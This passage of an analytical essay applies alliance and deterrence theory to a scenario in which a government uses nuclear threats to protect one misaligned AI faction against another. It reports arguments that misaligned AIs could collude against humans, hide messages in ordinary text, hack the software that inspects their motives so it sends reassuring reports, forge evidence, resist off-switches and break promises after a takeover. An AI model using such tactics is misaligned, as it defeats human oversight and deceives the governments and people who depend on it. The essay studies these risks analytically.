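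The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to create a channel for AI incidents. Their announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), give few details about how it would work. Before the Shenzhen summit in November, The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reported that it was still unclear what would count as an incident and who would answer at each end. The scholar Christopher LaRoche supported the idea but pointed out that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, neither government had a clear way to assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. That would be the central problem if B attacked Chinese systems from machines in the United States.

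By late November neither government appeared to have announced that the channel was working. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, dated the second round of the wider AI dialogue to 27 November. The first round, led by the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and Scott Bessent, took place in September under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade and finance officials may be able to set up such a channel, but they do not command nuclear forces. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA, in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

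Other channels could help with that. The US and Chinese militaries' working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Kang writes in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that Xi also proposed a crisis-communication mechanism among China, Russia and the United States. That would matter if a missile aimed at one of them had to fly over another, but the three leaders announced no agreement to create one. Kimball suggests technical talks on automated "firebreaks" to block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation.

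A hotline would be most useful before P had decided to strike. P could ask the host to disconnect B's machines, and the host might agree if it also feared B. But the Modern War Institute article warns that AI could convincingly imitate people in a nuclear chain of command. B might do this to make the host think P had already launched, or to make P think the host had refused to help.

If P decided to attack a data centre in another nuclear state, the strike would be dangerous with or without a hotline warning. A warning might persuade the host that P had no wider plans, but it would also give the host time to prepare its forces, and it would give B time to move if B was reading the messages. Without a warning, the host would have to judge the attack from its radar screens.

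## Could the state and the faction it protects rely on each other?

Even if no other nuclear state interfered, P's threat would depend on a partnership with A that either side might desert. In 1984, the political scientist Glenn Snyder described the same problem in human alliances. Allies fear abandonment, in which a partner deserts them, and entrapment, in which a partner drags them into a war they do not want.

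A would mostly fear abandonment, because P's leader could decide after an attack that A was not worth a nuclear strike. P would mostly fear entrapment. For example, A might raid B's data centres because it expected P's threat to deter B from retaliating. If B retaliated anyway, P would have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons in a fight that A had started.

Anything P did to calm one of these fears would make the other worse. An unconditional promise would reassure A but encourage it to take risks. A promise that excluded wars A provoked would discourage raids, but it would also give P's leader an excuse to back out, and A would know the leader might want one. B could then try to goad A into striking first.

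Snyder argued that how allies treat each other is also tied to how they treat their opponent. If P took a hard line with B, A would feel safer and might become reckless. If P opened talks with B, A might suspect that P was about to give it up in a deal.

Snyder compared the European alliances of 1904 to 1914 with NATO in the early 1980s and judged the dilemma more severe among several great powers than between two blocs. One likely reason is that allies could change sides more easily before 1914. Italy was allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary when the First World War began but joined their enemies the next year, whereas West Germany could hardly have joined the Soviet bloc. A would be more like Italy, since it could offer its services to another state or make peace with B. P could also switch its support to B.

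### What A's promises are worth after a victory

Suppose an AI faction promises a state advanced technology in return for protection. While its rival is a danger, the faction has to keep the state satisfied. Once the faction has beaten its rival, it no longer needs the state's protection, so the state can rely on the promise least when the technology is due.

This is a commitment problem, like the one that could lead P to strike B early. A side that is weak now has to promise its stronger opponent at least as much as the opponent could secure by fighting, but once it has grown strong, it would rather not give up what it promised. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) described commitment problems as a cause of war, and Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind several kinds of war that had seemed unrelated.

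The size of the shift matters. Suppose A has just beaten B, and P and A must divide 100 units of computing power this year and another 100 next year. A war would destroy 20% of whatever was at stake, the figure in Goldstein's own illustration. If P attacks now, it has an 80% chance of winning and keeping the remaining 160 units, so it expects 128.

If P waits and its chance of winning falls to 20%, A could expect to get 64 of next year's 100 units by fighting, so it would leave P no more than 36. Peace could still be better for P than war if A gave it all 100 units this year, for a total of 136. But if P's chance falls to 5%, A would leave it no more than 24 next year. Peace would then be worth at most 124 to P, so P would do better by attacking now.

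Goldstein expects shifts of this kind between humans and AI. AI systems improve fairly predictably with more data and computing power, but some abilities appear suddenly, and the systems may also speed up their own improvement. He concludes that humans cannot trust an AI to keep a bargain it makes today. A gradual shift is less dangerous because the two sides may be able to keep adjusting the terms. Profitable trade can also give the rising side less reason to reopen the bargain.

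A would also have reason to fear P. The best time for P to attack A would be just after B's defeat, when the war had weakened A and A had not yet used its victory to grow. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, fought Germany together until 1945 but were open rivals within about two years. A might therefore prefer not to defeat B completely, because P would have a reason to protect A only while B remained a threat.

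P's doubts about A would also weaken the nuclear threat during the war, because they reduce S, the loss P would suffer from A's defeat. Suppose B's victory is worth 0 to P. A's victory is worth 60 if A keeps its promises and 5 if it breaks them. If P puts the chance that A keeps its word at 50%, protecting A is worth

0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 5 = 32.5

If P puts the chance at 10%, protecting A is worth only

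0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 5 = 10.5

Since B's victory is worth 0, these figures are also the two values of S. Suppose P would lose 100 in a nuclear war, a low figure that assumes little foreign retaliation. P will then accept a 32.5% risk of war if it half trusts A, but only 10.5% if it hardly trusts A. B, as before, accepts up to 20%, so it gives way in the first case and outlasts P in the second. For B to give way, P must think A at least 27% likely to keep its word.

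If B learned that P distrusted A, perhaps from the cabinet's messages or a debate in the legislature, it could predict that P would not fight, even without knowing whether A was honest. A could therefore lose its protection even if it meant to keep every promise, and B's easiest way to defeat the threat might be to leak evidence, real or invented, that A planned to cheat.

Shulman suggested to Patel that AI systems could overcome some mistrust by handing over things whose benefits a government could verify at once. This would make the deal more attractive to P but the threat less believable. If A delivers in advance half of what it promised, P keeps that half even if B wins. Only the remaining 30 depends on A winning and then keeping its word, so at 50% trust S falls to 17.5, and B can outlast P.

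A would do better to help P over time rather than all at once, for example by running services for P that would stop if A fell. P would then lose those services if it abandoned A, and A would lose its protection if it stopped providing them. This would work only while A still had an enemy to fear.

P might instead try to keep A dependent by insisting on an off-switch or a limit on how far A could improve itself. Goldstein points out that such compromises are unusually difficult because they themselves shift power. If A accepted an off-switch, it would be weaker in every later dispute, and P could use the switch to hand A over to B as easily as to punish A for cheating.

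### Would the factions settle without humans?

A might not want a human partner at all. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk on the online forum LessWrong, argues in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* that AI systems with conflicting goals would still side with each other. He suggests they might, for example, inspect each other's code, hide messages in ordinary text, or build a joint successor that pursued a weighted mixture of their goals. His main argument, which does not depend on these methods, is that powerful parties can negotiate with each other faster than a weaker party can negotiate with them, so they get more chances to adjust the terms in their own favour.

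Ruthenis illustrates this with a tribe that meets two colonial powers who hate each other. The tribe's leader makes one of them a good offer to help trap the other. But the two powers meet each other far more often than either meets the tribe. The power that received the offer hints at it to win a point in another negotiation, its rival responds with a better offer, and the two end up exploiting the tribe together. A could likewise tell B what P had promised, then give up P's protection in return for some of B's data centres.

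A commenter on the essay objected that in most of colonial history, the colonial powers fought each other and native peoples took sides. The commenter thought the Cherokee had fared much better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock, and that their choice of allies probably mattered. Ruthenis asked how often colonised peoples had ended up better off by playing both sides. The United States expelled most of the Cherokee from their land in the 1830s, so their history suggests that a weaker party can find powerful allies but may not be able to rely on them for long.

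The same question came up in July 2025 in the comments on Daniel Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which misaligned AI systems take over the world. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had replied that humans could defend themselves better than the scenario assumed.

Tom Davidson, who researches the risk of an AI takeover, asked why misaligned AI systems would conspire with each other rather than with some group of humans, since a single defector could expose all the others. He thought humans could make more believable offers because they could use legal institutions they were committed to upholding. AI systems plotting to seize power would be breaking the law and lying, so they would have little reason to believe one another. Davidson compared them to revolutionaries who turn on each other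 after undermining the rule of law.

Lukas Finnveden, another AI researcher, doubted that humans would use this advantage. Even if they could prevent a takeover by credibly offering AI systems a large share of all future resources, he thought it less than 50% likely that they would. He also expected the AI systems to make sure that each kept some bargaining power after the takeover, so that they wouldn't have to trust each other's promises.

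Davidson agreed that humans might fail to make useful deals, but replied that a few people could make one without everyone's agreement. They might not have to offer much if extra resources soon lost their value to the AI. Finnveden answered that without a government's support, a few individuals would struggle to give AI systems lasting legal rights or any real bargaining power. This objection is weaker here because P is a government. P could write its promise to A into law, though a later legislature could repeal it.

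A commenter called GideonF suggested that one AI might help humans defeat two others in return for 80% of future resources, when an alliance of the three would have given it only a third. With just two factions, a settlement with B might give A half. P's offer of 80% would then be better only if A was more than 62.5% sure of receiving it, assuming A was sure that B would honour the settlement and ignoring the risk of losing the war. That threshold would be lower if A trusted B less.

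In the same discussion, Ruthenis rejected all such deals. He thought humans could neither verify nor enforce a bargain with a superintelligence, which would betray them once they were no longer useful. If he is right, P should assume that A will break its promises, and in the earlier example P would value A's victory at only 5.

These are informal arguments, and most of them concern AI systems far more capable than people. A and B still need human power stations and chip factories, so P would have more to bargain with than the tribe did. The two factions are already fighting, which suggests they find it hard to settle. But most wars eventually end, and P's threat would make this one more dangerous, which would give B a reason to make peace with A. Once they had settled, A might have little use for P.

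Shulman, who expects rogue AI systems to offer governments deals, told Patel that an AI could argue that it had never chosen the officials who governed it, that it had nothing against humans, and that treating a helpful partner well afterwards would require little of it. He found this last claim "not totally unbelievable", which gives P a fair reason to put the chance that A keeps its word above zero. But he also cited the conquest of the Aztecs as a warning, because the Spanish gradually subjugated the local groups that had helped them win.

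### Which faction would be the safer ally?

The calculation above assumed that B's victory was worth 0 to P, as if B had promised P nothing. But B could make the same promises as A. If B's victory would be worth 60 to P with those promises kept and 0 with them broken, S falls as P's trust in B rises. If P half trusts A, it values A's victory at 32.5. Once P thinks B is more than about 21% likely to be sincere, it values B's victory at over 12.5, so S falls below 20 and B can outlast P, even if P still thinks A is the better ally.

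B's behaviour during the war would tell P little about what B plans to do later. Both factions depend on people for now, so both have reason to treat people well whatever their plans. Patel compared the problem to Lyndon Johnson, who for decades convinced segregationist politicians that he was on their side, even though they knew him personally, and then did more for civil rights than any recent president.

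P's experts could examine the systems, but Goldstein notes that training produces plans that no designer wrote and nobody can easily read. He adds that an AI that behaves predictably in tests may surprise people elsewhere. Shulman points out that the tools for inspecting an AI's motives are also software. An AI that had hacked the computers running those tools could keep sending people reassuring reports.

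The rivalry between A and B might help, because each would gain by exposing the other's lies. Researchers have proposed a technique called debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In the discussion Kokotajlo started, Finnveden said debate would probably stop working once the AI systems were capable enough. The judge may be unable to check facts that only the AI systems know, or to find the flaw in a very long argument. People might then be unable to tell which faction was misaligned, or which technical proposals would leave humans in charge.

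Davidson thought anyone could still understand some evidence, such as signs that an AI had tried to copy itself out of its developers' control, or experiments showing that it knew an answer and withheld it. He found it plausible that an AI expecting such scrutiny would choose plans too complicated for a rival to explain, though this would limit its options.

P would have to worry about forged evidence, but genuine evidence might damage A just as much. Both factions are misaligned, so if each truthfully accused the other, P could conclude that neither would keep its word. S would then be close to 5, and P would have almost no reason to risk a nuclear war for A.

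### Threatening whichever faction attacks first

P could avoid choosing between the factions by threatening whichever one attacked first. In *Pivotal Deterrence*, Crawford (2003) studied states that tried to stop two adversaries from fighting each other. He called such a state a pivot, because it gets its influence from being able to turn towards either side.

Knopf (2006), in his *Book Review* of *Pivotal Deterrence*, explains that a pivot can make two threats. If one adversary would start a war only with the pivot's help, the pivot can threaten to stay neutral. If that adversary would start a war as long as the pivot stayed neutral, the pivot must threaten to help the other side. The pivot must deter both adversaries without making either feel safe enough to attack, so Crawford recommends keeping both unsure of what it would do.

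Suppose each faction would gain 40 by winning a war and lose 60 by losing it. Its chance of winning is 80% if P helps it and 20% if P helps its enemy. The expected results of attacking are then

with P's help: 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 60 = 20

against P: 0.2 × 40 − 0.8 × 60 = −40

If P is certain to join one side or the other, attacking is worthwhile only if the attacker thinks P is more than two-thirds likely to join its side. P can deter both factions by keeping each of them less confident than that of its support. If P firmly promised to support A no matter what A did, the promise would deter B but leave A free to attack. P could also take sides without nuclear weapons, by supplying electricity to one faction and cutting off the other.

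Another advantage of this approach for P is that it does not depend on A's gratitude. If P expects any victorious faction to break its promises, it has good reason to keep both factions alive and worried about each other. P wants to prevent a single winner, and B could believe this even if it knew that P distrusted A.

Another review of Crawford's book, *Pivotal Deterrence* (2004), lists the conditions he thinks necessary. Each adversary must see the other as more threatening than the pivot. The pivot must be at least as powerful as they are, prefer the status quo, and believe that both would go to war if they were sure of its support. P might meet the power condition while the factions still depend on human infrastructure, but could stop meeting it within a few years if they grow quickly. The factions might also find P more threatening than each other, and join forces against a nuclear state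 that could shut them both down.

Crawford examined two successes and two failures. In the 1870s the German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, kept Austria-Hungary and Russia from going to war. In the 1960s the United States kept Greece and Turkey from fighting over Cyprus, in part by warning Turkey in 1964 that NATO might not defend it if an invasion of the island brought in the Soviet Union. One of the failures was the American effort to calm the dispute between India and Pakistan over Kashmir.

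The other failure was Britain's attempt to restrain France and Germany in July 1914. The foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, did not clearly promise to fight for France. Historians have often blamed him for this, but Crawford interprets it as an effort to hold back both sides, and finds that it had some effect in the last days of the crisis, though not enough to prevent the war.

Crawford thinks the pivot's success depends mainly on whether the adversaries can find other useful allies. Knopf writes that the pivot must be "the only game in town". India could turn to the Soviet Union and Pakistan to China, whereas A and B could turn to any state with chips and spare electricity. A joint threat by the United States and China would leave the factions far fewer alternatives, because those two countries have most of the known computing power. But each government would have to trust the other not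 to make a private deal with one of the factions.

A pivot can also make matters worse by encouraging what Knopf calls a "blame game", in which each side tries to provoke the other into escalating so that the pivot will blame the other side for the war. AI factions could do this easily. A could provoke B with cyberattacks that P could not trace, then publicise B's response. If B responded by destroying A completely, P would have to decide whether to punish the only faction left or make terms with it, and B might expect P to make terms.

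Knopf complains that Crawford's theory gives policymakers little advice when conditions are not already favourable. This would be a serious gap for P, because A and B are already at war. P would have to obtain a truce before it could threaten whichever faction broke it.

### Assurances to B

P's threat would work only if B expected to do better by complying, whether P backed A or neither faction. P would have to convince B that it will strike if B attacks and that it will leave B alone otherwise. In the earlier example of mistaken strikes, B preferred to attack once it put the chance of being hit even if it complied above 12.5%. B would make the same calculation about deliberate betrayals, such as an attack by A under P's protection or a decision by P to shut B down a few years later.

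A more believable threat would leave P some room for error. If attacking A carried a 60% risk of nuclear war instead of the 30% in that example, B's expected result from attacking would be

0.4 × 40 − 0.6 × 160 = −80

B would then hold back as long as it thought the chance of losing its 160 even if it held back was below 50%. But no threat can deter a faction that is certain P will destroy it regardless of how the faction acts.

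B would have good reasons to doubt P's assurances. P's government regards B as misaligned, and a government normally wants developers to retrain or switch off a misaligned system. While B held back, A could keep growing stronger with P's help, so by Powell's reasoning B might do better to fight now than later.

*An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) argues that a powerful state finds it hard to commit to not exploiting its economic dominance, and that a weaker state may go to war to escape this even though it will probably lose. P could likewise keep its promise not to launch a missile and still weaken B by cutting off B's electricity or chips.

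B could also look at what happened to governments that accepted such assurances. American presidents have kept Kennedy's promise not to invade Cuba. But Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him. North Korean officials have cited Libya as a reason to keep their own weapons. B might conclude that it should keep some way of hurting P, but doing so would make P less willing to leave B alone.

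Legal protection might reassure B a little. Davidson's argument about human institutions applies to B as well as to A, so P could pass a law barring its government from shutting down B's machines while B kept the truce. Goldstein would go further and let AI systems take part in democratic politics, as citizens of existing countries or in a state of their own. But P's voters would probably object to giving such rights to a faction their government had just threatened with nuclear weapons, and B would know that the voters could elect a government that took the rights away.

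P would have to restrain A as well, because B would gain nothing by complying if A then attacked it. P could promise B to stop protecting A if A broke the truce. That would give B a better reason to hold back, but also a reason to fake an attack by A. A would again have to fear that P was about to abandon it.
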